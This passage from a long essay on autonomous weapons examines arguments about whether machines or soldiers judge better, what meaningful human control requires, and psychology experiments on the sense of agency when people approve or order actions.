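Heller also argues that soldiers need to understand other people's minds less often than critics suppose. The law of war mostly relies on things an attacker can see. Someone in enemy uniform is a lawful target even if they have privately decided not to fight. Someone who wants to surrender is protected only after showing it, for example by raising their hands or waving a white flag. Computers are good at tasks like recognising a uniform or a white flag.

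Heller concedes that a human is better placed than a machine to understand what is going on if the boys' toy guns look real and nothing their mother shouts makes clear that they are toys. Machines would also struggle to weigh an attack's military value against the likely harm to civilians, although Heller doubts that soldiers do this well either.

This is a fair account of what the law requires, but the ICRC also wants a human to have the chance to hold fire even when an attack would be lawful.

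### Robots that never get angry

Ronald Arkin, who proposed the "ethical governor", argues that weapons without the emotions that cloud soldiers' judgement could stop killing the moment it became unlawful. In his design, the laws of war are stored in long-term memory and apply to every mission, and changing them requires two keys, so a single officer could not order the robot to shoot people it had identified as civilians. Human soldiers can also refuse such orders, but Heller thinks they are far more likely than the robot to obey.

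In *Autonomous weapons as a solution to war crimes?*, a discussion paper for Article 36, James Dawes (2022) replies that this misunderstands where atrocities come from. After the Holocaust, researchers looked for traits that set the perpetrators apart, and found that millions of harmless people had the same traits. Dawes concludes that personality matters less than the system around a person, such as an army that trains its soldiers to see the enemy as inferior. Artificial intelligence comes out of such systems too. Google's software labelled Black people as gorillas and an Amazon hiring algorithm marked down women, although neither program was capable of hatred.

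This is a good reply to Arkin, because two keys protect against a rogue officer but not against a government that wants a massacre and controls both. But it is awkward for defenders of human judgement, because if ordinary people commit atrocities when a system leads them to, putting a human in charge of each killing is not much of a safeguard.

Human soldiers do add the ability to refuse, though only a few use it. During the My Lai massacre in 1968, the American helicopter pilot Hugh Thompson landed between the soldiers and a group of villagers and got some of the villagers out. The same army had trained him and the men doing the killing. His commanders could not have removed his ability to refuse by changing a setting.

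Dawes also points out that most harm to civilians in war comes from mistakes and from "collateral damage" that armies have come to accept, and much less from atrocities. Heller cites an estimate that misidentification caused 70% of civilian deaths in Afghanistan and Iraq, and another that puts the figure for Afghanistan at 50%. Some of these mistakes were no doubt due to fear, but a weapon that feels no fear will still kill the wrong people if it is bad at recognising targets.

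### Killing without passion

Arkin and Heller mostly have in mind killing driven by strong emotion. In *Crimes of Dispassion* (2023), the political theorists Neil Renic and Elke Schwarz accept that soldiers murder people out of rage and hatred, but say that some of the worst killing in history was calm and methodical. They object to "intensified systematization", in which classifying people and calculating how best to eliminate them become paramount, but not to all organisation in war, since the laws of war are themselves a kind of system. They find such systematization in colonial wars, ethnic cleansing and genocide, where the killers put people into a despised category, often killed them without strong feeling, and spread the responsibility among many people.

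One of their cases is the Second Boer War, in which British forces under Herbert Kitchener organised drives against the Boer guerrillas like a sporting shoot and measured success by a weekly "bag" of killed, captured and wounded. They also cleared the country of anything that could sustain the guerrillas, including women and children, and a farmer's wife could not avoid removal by showing that she had done nothing.

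Renic and Schwarz argue that autonomous weapons devalue their targets in a similar way, because a system that sorts people into categories suppresses the differences between them, including some that might make an attack unjust. The comparison is apt in one respect, since someone who fits a target profile can't show that they shouldn't be attacked, except in ways the weapon's designers thought of.

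But the British campaign was wrong mainly because of whom it targeted. The law of war also puts people into categories, and a profile that covered only uniformed soldiers who were not surrendering would be far more defensible than Kitchener's. Humans also carried out the drives. They could consider each family they came across, and they mostly did what the system required. The case is a good reason to worry about systems, but it gives little support to the idea that a human at the point of killing will restrain them.

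Renic and Schwarz also claim that systematic killing wears down the moral agency of those who take part, which is harder to assess. Heller reports that drone operators have much lower rates of post-traumatic stress disorder than soldiers in close combat. That might mean that distance dulls the conscience, but the operators' physical safety could explain the difference by itself.

In *Lethal Autonomous Weapons and the Rise of Violence without Moral Restraints*, the legal scholar Gökhan Güneysu warns of "moral deskilling", the loss of people's ability to make moral judgements as they come to depend on machines. Güneysu argues that soldiers normally acquire military virtues through repeated practice, so they will lose them if machines do the job instead. The explanation draws on the psychologist Herbert Kelman, who in 1973 identified three things that weaken restraints on violence. Authorisation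 relieves people of the need to judge for themselves, routine leaves them fewer occasions to do so, and dehumanisation makes the victims seem not to matter. Güneysu expects soldiers to treat a weapon's choices like orders from a seasoned veteran once it has had a run of successes.

Güneysu's first case study is the American "signature strikes" in Pakistan and Afghanistan, in which drone crews attacked unidentified men for behaviour that matched a pattern associated with terrorism. People made the final decision each time, but they relied heavily on the pattern. This suggests that humans can apply a target profile almost as mechanically as a machine does. The case doesn't show that the crews used to judge better and had lost the skill.

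Heller's evidence also raises doubt about how much skill there is to lose. If experienced air-defence officers are as biased as trainees, practice may not build much. However, judging whether an aircraft is hostile is different from judging whether it is right to kill someone, and people might get better at one without improving at the other.

Deskilling, if it happens, is also a problem for Heller, because certification depends on people who know what can go wrong in a battle. If machines had done an army's fighting for thirty years, it might have hardly anyone left with that knowledge.

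### The exchange in 2025

The *Harvard National Security Journal*, which had published Heller's article, followed it with a symposium of two critical responses and a rejoinder by Heller.

In their response, Schwarz and Renic deny that the critics' argument depends on soldiers being good, or even mostly good. They say the law of war was made for flawed people, with human capacities and limits in mind. They also say it matters that a machine has no conception of the value of life or the horror of a violent death.

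Schwarz and Renic also take up Heller's reply to the ICRC on intent. Like Leveringhaus with the mortar, Heller gave examples of established ways of attacking without a specific target. The Mark 46 torpedo, in service since the 1960s, seeks out any submarine within range, and in "reconnaissance by fire" soldiers shoot at a suspected position to see whether anyone moves or shoots back. They answer that soldiers who don't know whom they are shooting at still understand what it means to kill a person. But so does a commander who launches an autonomous weapon. The launch may come an hour before the attack, but that delay matters no more here than it does with a cruise missile.

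Schwarz and Renic are more convincing about machines. Heller had cited software that sorted photographs of consumer goods with 94.78% accuracy and a security system that recognised some types of gun with nearly 95% certainty. The first figure came from the software company's own material, and the second from a promotional video for a product meant for places such as shopping malls and hotels.

Even if a system really were 95% accurate, that might not be good enough. Suppose it is right 95% of the time about both armed and unarmed people, and one person in a hundred on a street is armed. Among a thousand people, it would flag nine or ten who were armed and about fifty who were not, so roughly five in six of the people it flagged would be unarmed. The errors Heller finds in human soldiers include forgetting how rare real targets are.

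The other respondent, the legal scholar Marta Bo, questioned setting humans against machines. She argued that many armies are combining the two, so what matters is how they work together. She also noted that there are few statistics on human targeting errors, which makes it hard to compare them with a machine's.

Heller (2025), in *The Fetishization of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, concedes that companies exaggerate and that machines may not match soldiers in dense cities for decades, if ever. But in his view, a state may use an autonomous weapon in a given situation only if it can show that the weapon would follow the law at least as well as soldiers would. He expects weapons to meet this standard sooner in the air and at sea. He adds that machines can train without rest, whereas no army can train its soldiers under a realistic fear of death.

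He then asks what his critics would say if autonomous weapons did turn out to kill fewer civilians. They need to answer this, and he is right that Schwarz and Renic don't make their answer clear. He is less convincing when he says that his position, unlike theirs, is falsifiable. A trial comparing one weapon with one group of soldiers could go against him, but he predicts that machines will "one day" do better, and no number of failed trials could refute a prediction with no deadline. His critics' view that it is wrong to let machines kill people is a moral claim, not a prediction, so it is no worse for being unfalsifiable than the view that torture is wrong.

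### A Ranger's mistake

In *We Shot the Wrong People*, an article for the Modern War Institute at West Point, Ramos (2026) argues for human judgement from experience. In August 2009 Ray Ramos was leading a platoon of US Army Rangers in the mountains of eastern Afghanistan, twenty hours into a firefight. Radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was closing in. Snipers with powerful scopes reported movement, and the machine-gun team confirmed it. Ramos authorised them to fire, and they fired at the wrong place. A bullet wounded one Ranger, and a ricochet nearly blinded another.

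Ramos thinks artificial intelligence might have helped by combining the sensor feeds and pointing out contradictions, and accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean. But Ramos wants humans to make the decision in close ground combat. A child crouching by a road could be playing, hiding, injured or planting a bomb. Soldiers work out which from the context, and Ramos argues that this takes judgement, while AI only computes.

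At first sight the story is better evidence for Heller, because an elite unit with every advantage, led by someone trying hard to get it right, shot its own side. The remark about computing describes how a machine arrives at an answer, not how often it would be wrong about the child.

The story does illustrate that a person can exercise agency in a bad decision. Ramos had reasons for attacking that position at that moment, could have waited, and immediately told the commander that the decision and the responsibility were Ramos's own. A commander who had released an autonomous weapon over the ridge could also have accepted responsibility, but could not have said why this position had seemed to be the enemy's, because nobody would have thought so before the weapon fired.

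### Judging well and being able to judge

The objection that autonomous weapons will kill more of the wrong people depends on soldiers usually judging better than machines do. Heller has shown that nobody should take this for granted. Whether it is true probably varies with the kind of battle, and for most kinds there is not yet much evidence about the machines.

The ICRC's argument about agency requires only that soldiers make a decision, even a bad one. Ramos made a decision, just as someone who votes for a terrible candidate has still voted. Heller's experiments therefore don't refute the argument, but they weaken it somewhat, because a terrified recruit who pulls the trigger by reflex has hardly made a decision.

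The ability to judge isn't enough either. To return to Heyns's comparison with the mandatory death penalty, a defendant whose judge was free to choose the sentence but slept through the trial would not be much better off than one facing a mandatory sentence. So the argument depends on soldiers using that ability at least some of the time.

It is hard to find out how often soldiers exercise this judgement. A mistaken killing leaves a body and is sometimes investigated, but there is usually no record of a soldier who notices that a gun is a toy and walks on. Heller plays down mercy by citing a figure from Vietnam, where about 90% of soldiers fired at the enemy in combat. But the figure counts soldiers rather than decisions, so it may include some who fired on one occasion and spared someone on another. We know of one case of mercy at Anzio in the Second World War only because a British soldier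 who was there told the story. He and other soldiers saw a German enjoying the spring weather in full view of them, discussed whether to kill him, and scared him away instead.

Soldiers could also use their judgement often and still do more harm than a machine. Suppose an autonomous gun would wrongly kill eight farmers because their tools look like rifles to its sensors. A tired platoon in the same place would recognise six of them as farmers, but would panic and shoot nine other civilians whom the gun would not have shot. The platoon would wrongly kill eleven people in total. Anyone who preferred the platoon because its judgement saved six farmers would have to accept three more deaths.

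An army might not have to choose between the soldier and the gun. If the gun fired only when both identified someone as an enemy, just two of these civilians would die, though more enemy fighters would probably escape. This is close to what Ramos recommends, and it fits Bo's point that armies are combining humans with machines. But it works only if the soldier keeps judging independently, and people tend to trust a machine's recommendations too much.

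## Can meaningful human control keep the link close?

One reply to the ICRC's argument is that autonomy in a weapon is acceptable as long as people keep enough control over it, as with a gun that fires only when a soldier agrees. Supporters of this reply usually ask for "meaningful human control". The term means whatever kind and degree of human control is ethically or legally sufficient, but it doesn't specify how much that is.

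### From a policy paper to a definition

The phrase became prominent through Article 36, the non-profit that later published Moyes's work on target profiles. Its April 2013 paper, *Killer Robots: UK Government Policy on Fully Autonomous Weapons*, examined a British government pledge that the operation of weapon systems would always remain under human control. Article 36 welcomed the pledge but thought the policy behind it was so ambiguous that it might mean nothing. Even a Harpy is under human control in the sense that a person launches it. Article 36 asked instead for a legal obligation to keep individual attacks under meaningful human control. In a briefing for members of parliament, Article 36 (2015) explained that such control had to be more than a person pressing a button in response to a computer's prompt.

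UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, pointed out in 2014 that people were using "meaningful human control" without the words "individual attacks", and so might mean control over weapon systems, over the selection and attack of targets, or over each attack. A defence ministry can have firm control over a weapon system, because it tests every unit and decides who may use it, while nobody controls which truck a particular unit hits. Even "individual attack" is ambiguous. The crew of a Harpy controls the attack if it begins with the launch, but not if the attack is the dive onto a particular radar.

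The vagueness of "meaningful human control" probably helped the phrase spread, because governments could discuss how much control people should have without settling their disagreement about what an autonomous weapon was. Britain's defence ministry reserved the word "autonomous" for machines that could understand a commander's broader intentions, which did not exist, while the American definition covered weapons already in service.

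In its 2018 report, the ICRC defined meaningful human control in ethical terms, as control that preserves the agency and moral responsibility of the people who decide to use force. This requires a "sufficiently direct and close connection" between what the user intends and what the weapon does in a specific attack.

Under this definition, meaningful human control always keeps the link close, because control that let the link become diffuse wouldn't count as meaningful. The important question is whether any control short of a person choosing each target could qualify. The ICRC allows for this possibility, although it doesn't think predictability alone is enough.

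### Tracking and tracing

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), the philosophers Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven try to work out what counts as meaningful human control. They begin with ways a person can be involved without being in control. One is to sit at the controls with no job except to press a button when a light comes on. Or a person's actions may make a real difference to what happens, although the person doesn't understand the machine or can't respond properly in the circumstances.

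They borrow their idea of control from John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility. On that theory, people are responsible for an action if the process that led to it responds to reasons and is their own. Agoraphobes who see someone hurt in the street but can't go out to help fail the first condition, because recognising the reason to help makes no difference to what they do. People who act because they were brainwashed fail the second. But someone who settles an important matter by tossing a coin is still responsible for the result, because they chose that method.

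This theory doesn't require free will to be a special power only humans have, so handing part of a decision to a machine doesn't automatically remove anyone's responsibility. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat the weapon as part of the process through which people act, and adapt both of the theory's conditions to it.

The first condition, tracking, requires the system to respond to the relevant human reasons. They explain it using Robert Nozick's analysis of knowledge, in which you know something only if you would have believed otherwise had the facts been different. A thermometer tracks the temperature in this sense. A weapon tracks the presence of children if it would detect them when they were there and report none when they weren't. It must also respond to what it detects in the way the relevant people would have reason to want.

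A weapon could pass every test and still respond to the wrong thing, so correct results aren't enough for meaningful human control. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a program that learned to tell photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies by detecting snow in the background. Its answers were right as long as only the wolves were photographed in snow, but it would have classified a husky in the snow as a wolf.

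The second condition, tracing, requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to be in a position to understand what it can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also be in a position to understand that others may justifiably hold them to account for those effects. Their responsibility can come from an earlier act, as with drunk drivers, who may be unable to control the car but are responsible because they chose to drink.

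One person has to meet both requirements because otherwise the people who understand the weapon may not be the ones who accept responsibility for its use. Programmers may know a weapon's limits well but assume that the army is responsible for how it is used, while commanders may accept that responsibility but overestimate what the weapon can do. This leaves a responsibility gap even though everyone has acted in good faith.

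Understanding an autonomous weapon demands a lot of a commander. Dan Saxon, a former war crimes prosecutor whom Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven cite, lists what a general should consider before deploying an autonomous drone, including its range and explosive power, whether it can follow the law where it will be used, how much human supervision the mission requires, whether staff could switch it off at once, whether the enemy could tamper with its software, and how well its operators are trained. Designers therefore have a duty to build weapons that a busy commander can realistically check.

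Neither condition requires anyone to approve a strike shortly before it happens, and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven disagree with Asaro on this point. They are more sympathetic to Roorda's view that commanders keep enough control by following NATO's targeting procedures, but they object that a procedure can require commanders to understand a weapon without giving them that understanding. They thought that the robots of 2018 would fail the tracking condition if used on an ordinary battlefield, but that future weapons might meet it if armies used them only in suitable operations.

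### Radar vehicles on a salt flat

Suppose transport planes have to cross a salt flat at nine in the evening. The enemy has several trucks there with radars that guide anti-aircraft missiles, and scouts have confirmed that the flat is otherwise empty. At eight, a commander launches a loitering munition, which will search the flat for forty minutes and dive on the first vehicle that emits the right kind of radar signal. The commander has trained with the weapon, knows what it tends to misidentify, and expects to answer for whatever it hits.

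Both conditions seem to hold. The commander's reason for attacking applies to every truck, and nothing on the flat is likely to give the commander a reason for restraint that the weapon would fail to respond to. Whether a weapon tracks someone's reasons therefore depends partly on where they use it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven make the same point about self-driving cars, arguing that a car that can't cope with cyclists may still be under control if it has its own lane.

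Now change one fact at a time, leaving everything else as it was.

| What changes | Tracking | Tracing |
|---|---|---|
| The search area includes a clinic, and the commander would want the weapon to spare a truck parked beside it | Fails, because the weapon detects radars but not clinics | Holds |
| Headquarters cancels the flight at ten past eight, and nobody can recall the weapon | Fails, because the reason has gone and the weapon attacks anyway | Holds |
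| A civilian weather radar on the flat emits a similar signal | Fails, even if the weapon happens to find a truck first | Holds |
| The commander wrongly believes that the weapon avoids buildings, and its engineers know better but leave its use to the army | Holds, because the flat has no buildings | Fails, because nobody has both the knowledge and the sense of responsibility |
| The commander understands the weapon but thinks only the manufacturer will have to answer for it, and the manufacturer thinks the reverse | Holds | Fails, for the same reason |
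| The commander knows about the clinic and wants the truck beside it destroyed regardless | Holds | Holds |

A radio link that let the commander recall the weapon would fix the second case, unless the enemy jammed the link. In the fourth case, the weapon does exactly what the commander wanted and nobody dies by mistake, but the commander was lucky that the flat had no buildings. The commander would have launched the same weapon over a town with the same confidence.

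The last and most awkward case is a war crime committed with a weapon that is under meaningful human control. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that this can happen. They say that control is necessary but not sufficient for a system to be morally good, and that the commander in such a case is plainly guilty. They seem right about the guilt. But if a wrongdoer's own reasons can satisfy the tracking condition, a callous commander will find it easier to stay in control than a scrupulous one, since there are fewer reasons for the weapon to track.

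A Russian drone attack on the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026 raises this problem in practice. According to *Faster, not wiser* (Moffett, 2026), the drones were completely beyond their operators' control and used artificial intelligence to find fuel canisters, which someone had identified near a petrol station. One drone misjudged its flight path and exploded near people running for shelter, killing three of them. That navigation error could have happened with many kinds of weapon, so the choice of target profile is more relevant here. Moffett thinks that treating all fuel canisters as targets is probably a war crime. Fuel might be for a tank or an ambulance, and a drone that recognises only canisters can't respond to the difference. The tracking condition therefore failed if the people who sent the drones cared about that difference, but it may have held if they didn't.

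Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also differ from the ICRC about who must be linked to the outcome. The ICRC wants a close connection to the user's intent, but a weapon can meet the tracking condition by responding to the reasons of designers, lawmakers or policymakers instead. Suppose the law requires manufacturers to install software that blocks attacks near clinics, and the software stops the callous commander's attack. The weapon is then under human control, because it does what the lawmakers had reason to want. This is a good result, but it doesn't bring the outcome closer to the commander's decision to use force.

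The Modern War Institute's *What is meaningful human control anyway* defends a similarly broad view, in which control also includes the work of a weapon's developers and of the campaign planner who authorised its use in an area. Ignoring these people would mean missing chances to prevent harm. But they make their decisions before anyone knows much about a particular attack, so their control can't replace what someone might learn later.

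### Levels, directives and decisions made in advance

An inspector would find it hard to establish whether a weapon would have responded to a clinic that wasn't there. Daniele Amoroso and Guglielmo Tamburrini propose something closer to a rulebook. They think human control has to prevent malfunctioning weapons from harming civilians, ensure that someone can bear criminal responsibility, and leave decisions about people's lives to moral agents. How much control this takes depends on the weapon and the situation, so they use a scale adapted from the roboticist Noel Sharkey:

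1. A person selects the target and starts the attack.
2. Software suggests targets and a person chooses among them.
3. Software selects a target and a person has to approve it.
4. Software selects and attacks targets while a person watches and can stop it.
5. Software selects and attacks targets within limits that people set at the planning stage or at launch.

By default, every weapon would need control at level 1 or 2. States could agree on rules for exceptions, based on what a weapon is for, where it is used and how it works. Level 4 might be enough for a system that only shoots down incoming missiles. Level 3 might be enough for attacks on people at sea or in a desert with no civilians, though somebody would still have to check whether the people were wounded or surrendering. The ability to loiter, learn or operate in a swarm would be a reason for more control.

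The munition over the salt flat operates at level 5, which Amoroso and Tamburrini would rule out unless the area and the time were so limited that the choice of target was really the commander's. They accept a salvo of missiles fired at a particular line of tanks, even if the missiles divide the tanks among themselves. But they are wary of the British Brimstone missile when it looks for targets inside a box that an operator has drawn. In 2007 the Royal Air Force asked for a version that let a person select the target, because this autonomous mode did not fit the rules of engagement in Afghanistan. A forty-minute search of a salt flat is probably further from a human choice than Brimstone's search of a box, so Amoroso and Tamburrini would presumably forbid it.

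This would prevent some attacks in which very little could go wrong. Amoroso and Tamburrini think the caution is worthwhile because commanders often can't be sure that the battlefield hasn't changed since they made their plans. That is a good reason in a city, but a weaker one on a salt flat that scouts have just checked. Their scale also records who does what, not how well they do it, so an officer who approves every target within two seconds is still at level 3. Amoroso and Tamburrini therefore also want better training, and weapons that can explain their choice of target in terms an operator can understand.

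Devitt argues that training can speed up soldiers' reflexes but not careful thought, and so proposes advance control directives, in which commanders do the careful thinking before the weapon is active. Control is also hard when weapons are slow or numerous, because people lose concentration watching a machine that does nothing for days and can't follow many machines at once. Devitt suggests aiming for meaningful human *command*, in which someone is responsible for a weapon without constantly controlling it.

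For the salt flat, a directive might specify the type of radar, the boundaries and end time of the search, a minimum distance from buildings, and what the weapon does if headquarters cancels the flight. Preparing the directive would help with tracing, since the commander would have to work with the weapon extensively beforehand. Investigators could also compare the directive with what the weapon did.

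The directive would help with tracking only in situations that the commander thought of. A rule that the weapon must hold fire in any situation the directive doesn't cover would work only if the weapon could detect that a situation was new. A program that mistakes a husky for a wolf because of the snow may assign its answer just as high a confidence score as when it is right.

Van Diggelen, van den Bosch and colleagues at TNO, a Dutch research organisation, propose in *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams* (2023) that a machine may carry out a moral decision but must not make one. They define a moral decision as one that affects human values such as safety or privacy. A guided torpedo, they think, makes no moral decision when it hits a ship, because humans made that decision when they fired it. They are less sure about a naval mine that explodes when it recognises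 the sound of a certain ship, or an unmanned boat programmed to neutralise any vessel it classifies as a threat. They concede there is no clear boundary, and leave experts to judge how much freedom a machine has in interpreting its instructions.

This distinction is a useful warning against target profiles that call for judgement. Whether a boat is a threat leaves far more room for interpretation than whether a truck emits a certain signal. But the distinction is a poor measure of how close the link is. A pressure mine can't interpret anything, so by this standard it seems only to carry out the decision of the soldier who laid it, even when it kills a farmer after the war. The tracking condition gives a better answer, because nothing about the farmer could have stopped the mine from exploding.

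Van Diggelen and colleagues also distinguish between control exercised before a moral problem arises and control exercised at the time. Deciding early gives people more time to think but poorer information than they would have later. They recommend settling as much as possible in advance while leaving room for last-minute changes. On the salt flat, the commander could write a directive beforehand and then confirm each truck before the weapon dives. But they warn against giving decisions to people who have too little time or information to make them, and who may then be blamed for a badly designed system.

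### Responsibility without dignity

The trucks on the salt flat have crews, so if the munition destroys one, it may kill a driver and a radar operator whom the commander never considered as individuals. Both conditions would still hold. An anti-personnel autonomous weapon could in principle meet them too. It would spare medics, the wounded and anyone trying to surrender, because its designers and the commander wanted it to, but no human would have considered any of the soldiers it killed. Heyns and Asaro would object to this weapon as much as to any other autonomous weapon.

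Philosophers developed the idea of meaningful human control mainly to deal with responsibility. Veluwenkamp (2022), in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, describes the term as an attempt to specify the right kind of control for avoiding responsibility gaps. A theory can succeed at that without addressing the view that each victim is entitled to a human decision.

*Autonomous control is human control*, an article on the ICRC's blog, suggests that if people find the ethical arguments against autonomous weapons persuasive, it might be better to require a minimum level of human involvement in its own right than to confuse it with control. Separating the two is clearer, but it doesn't explain why anyone owes the victim that involvement.

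A better response is that tracking already provides much of what respect for victims could plausibly require. A weapon that tracked the commander's reasons would have spared the fighter who raised his hands in the riverbed. If respecting people means taking care that the reasons for an attack apply to them, using a weapon with good tracking is one way to do that. Respect also requires the reasons to be decent, which the tracking condition doesn't guarantee.

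No one can list all the decent reasons beforehand, either. Orwell wasn't following a rule when he spared the man who was holding up his trousers. To track Orwell's reasons, a weapon would have to respond to whatever might have moved him, including things he had never thought about. Building such a weapon would mean building something close to human judgement. For now, having a person look at the target is probably more reliable, if there is time.

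### Control at machine speed

Elke Schwarz, the critic of systematic killing who debated Heller, doubts that there will be meaningful human control over autonomous weapons. *The (im)possibility of meaningful human control for lethal autonomous weapon systems* (2018), an article on the ICRC's blog, begins with the idea that technology is never just a tool. Smartphones, for example, have changed what people expect and pay attention to in ways that landlines did not. Autonomous weapons could likewise change how soldiers think about using force.

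Schwarz expects several obstacles to control. People tend to think quickly and uncritically when they deal with computers. AI systems can take account only of what someone has turned into data, which is easier for chairs and cats than for friendship or enmity, and even their programmers may not be able to follow the calculations. When trading algorithms helped crash American share prices within minutes in 2010, it took years to work out what had happened. Weapons such as the Phalanx also leave an operator hardly any time to intervene. Schwarz concludes that meaningful human control may be a valuable legal concept, but that lawmakers shouldn't confuse it with real moral agency.

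The best reply to the objection about speed is that people can do their thinking before the weapon fires. The crew of a Phalanx can do it before switching the gun on, because the same reason for firing covers every incoming missile. Speed is a problem when relevant facts can change faster than anyone can react, but even then an army can often choose to act more slowly. The munition over the salt flat could circle for a minute while the commander checked a truck's surroundings. The truck might switch off its radar and escape in that time, so the army would have to accept some failures in return for more control.

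Schwarz could answer that armies want these weapons largely because they are fast, and that a commander whose enemy doesn't wait will soon want to get rid of the minute. This is quite likely, and it is a reason to doubt that armies will keep control voluntarily. It is perhaps also a reason for a rule that binds both sides, but it doesn't show that control is impossible.

Nobody can follow the weapon's calculations, but commanders can't follow what happens in a sergeant's brain either. They rely on experience of when sergeants make mistakes. Tests can show when a weapon makes mistakes, as long as it doesn't change afterwards and the army uses it in places like those where it was tested. An army could meet these conditions much more easily on a salt flat than in a city. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven are also sceptical about chaotic battlefields, so the disagreement is mainly about whether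 there are enough simpler places for control to be worth pursuing.

Schwarz has since raised a different objection. In *On the new demise of ethics*, Schwarz (2025) argued that ethics had "taken a leave of absence" as artificial intelligence became basic infrastructure for armed forces. *The Ethics of Responsibility in a World of Military AI*, a September 2026 essay in *Ethics & International Affairs*, develops this argument. Schwarz writes that most efforts to make military AI responsible focus on legal compliance, although not everything lawful is ethical. The word "responsibility" comes from the Latin for pledging something in return, and Schwarz takes it to describe a relation between people, in which those affected by force count as humans and not as datapoints. Schwarz would ask whether what we are doing now is likely to lead to a more violent future, instead of how to make weapons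 comply with the law.

DKI APCSS's *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* (2026), from an American defence institute in Hawaii, similarly warns that following rules is different from exercising judgement, and traceability from accountability. Both criticisms apply to one way of putting meaningful human control into practice. An army could keep a file on the salt flat attack that recorded who approved the munition and which courses they had taken, although the commander had never thought about the crews of the trucks.

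But Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say explicitly that tracing is about more than finding someone to blame afterwards. They want people who understand what they are doing, feel responsible for it and will act to prevent harm. The reasons that a weapon should track don't have to be legal ones either, and could include a reason to spare someone whom the law allows a soldier to kill. So Schwarz's objection counts more against what governments may do with the idea than against the idea itself.

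Legal compliance also has value, which Schwarz's contrast makes easy to overlook. The patients in the clinic are safer if the law makes the commander keep the weapon away from it, even if the commander cares only about avoiding prison. Whether these weapons will make the future more violent is also an important question, but a close link doesn't answer it. An army could control each strike perfectly and still start more wars because strikes had become cheap.

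Schwarz's point about uncritical trust in computers is harder to answer by argument. It applies to the commander who confirms each truck as well as the officer at level 3, because both are useful only if they sometimes disagree with the machine for good reasons. Psychologists can test whether people in that position do so.

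## Does human approval preserve agency in practice?

Some armies now use decision-support systems, which leave the formal decision to an officer. In principle, this keeps the decision closely linked to its consequences, because the officer chooses a particular target and can say no. But an officer who approves whatever the software proposes contributes little to the decision. Whether officers do more than that in practice is an empirical question, and psychologists have studied parts of it, mostly in experiments with students that used small sums of money and mild electric shocks.

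### How people feel when a machine chooses

The sense of agency is the feeling of being the author of an action and its effects. People asked about it directly may give answers that make them look good, so psychologists often measure it through time perception instead. A participant presses a key, hears a tone a fraction of a second later, and estimates the delay. People judge the delay to be shorter when they pressed the key voluntarily than when something else moved their finger, such as a magnetic pulse to the part of the brain that controls movement. Psychologists call this effect intentional binding and treat a shorter estimate as a sign of a stronger sense of agency.

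Berberian, Sarrazin and colleagues used the method to study autopilots in *Automation Technology and Sense of Control* (2012). Thirteen people from a French aerospace laboratory, none of them expert at controlling aircraft, watched over a simulated plane and steered it around other traffic. In the first condition, which had the least automation, they chose a new heading, entered it and pressed a button to engage it. In the second, the computer chose the heading. In the third, it also entered the heading, so participants only pressed the button. In the fourth, the computer did everything. After each manoeuvre, participants estimated the time between the command and a message about whether it had worked. Their estimates grew longer with every increase in automation, and their ratings of how far they had caused the manoeuvre fell.

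When participants only pressed a button, their role resembled that of an officer approving a target that software has picked. They felt less involved than when they had chosen the heading themselves, but more involved than when they only watched. The experiment was small and nobody's life depended on the result, so it can't show how large the effect would be in a command post. Researchers have also found intentional binding only over delays of up to about four seconds, and many missiles take much longer to arrive.

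### Obeying orders and giving them

An officer who approves a target usually stands in the middle of a chain, with commanders above and a crew below. In *Coercion Changes the Sense of Agency in the Human Brain*, Caspar, Christensen and colleagues (2016) studied people at the bottom of such a chain. Participants worked in pairs, and one could earn a little money by taking money from the other or giving them a painful electric shock. Sometimes that person chose freely, and sometimes the experimenter stood beside them and told them what to do.

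In the first experiment, participants estimated the delay between the key press and the tone at 370 milliseconds on average when they chose freely and 437 when they followed orders. Their estimates under orders were about the same as when their movements were passive. In a second experiment, participants rated their responsibility at 87% when they chose freely and 35% under orders, and their brains responded less strongly to the tone after an ordered action. Orders reduced the feeling of authorship whether they were to harm the other person or to spare them.

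*Only giving orders?* (Caspar, Cleeremans and Haggard, 2018) tested whether people who give orders feel the agency that those who obey them lose. Women in groups of three took turns as commander, agent and victim, and the analysis of the first experiment included 35 participants. Agents again gave longer estimates under orders (487 milliseconds against 437). Commanders gave almost the same estimate when they ordered the agent (477) as when they watched the agent choose (475). By this measure, commanders did not gain the feeling of agency that agents lost, although they rated their own responsibility at about 82%.

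In the second experiment, commanders felt 90% responsible when the agent had to obey their orders, and 42% when the agent was free to ignore them. In a third condition, a computer showed the agent a random order, whatever the commander had chosen, and the agent had to follow it. Commanders then felt 64% responsible, although they had no influence over any particular shock. If this carried over to war, commanders might feel more responsible for an unpredictable weapon than for a soldier who can disobey, which is the opposite of what critics of autonomous weapons tend to fear. However, one set of ratings from 31 young women is weak evidence.

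The two experiments also had conflicting results on whether giving orders makes people harsher. In the first, participants ordered slightly more shocks as commanders than they gave as free agents (32 against 29 out of 60), but in the second they ordered fewer (31 against 36).

*Commanding or Being a Simple Intermediary* looked at people who pass orders on, as an officer does when forwarding an approved target to a crew. Intermediaries and commanders gave similar estimates of the delay but differed in how responsible they felt. The study had no condition in which participants acted directly, so it can't show whether both groups had a strong sense of agency or a weak one.

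Most of these participants were civilians. In *The effect of military training on the sense of agency*, civilian students showed the usual gap between free and ordered actions, but junior cadets had a weak sense of agency even when they chose freely. Trained officers had a stronger sense of agency than the cadets. This suggests training can help, but the study compared different people at different career stages, so it is also possible that people with a stronger sense of agency are more likely to become officers.

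### Feeling like the author and being the author

None of these experiments measured agency itself. Someone who presses a disconnected button at a pedestrian crossing may feel that they stopped the traffic. A general who signs an order after a week of thought, and reads the next day that forty people died, may feel little, but has exercised about as much agency as anyone in a war does. Participants who shocked someone on the experimenter's orders could still have refused, however passive they felt.

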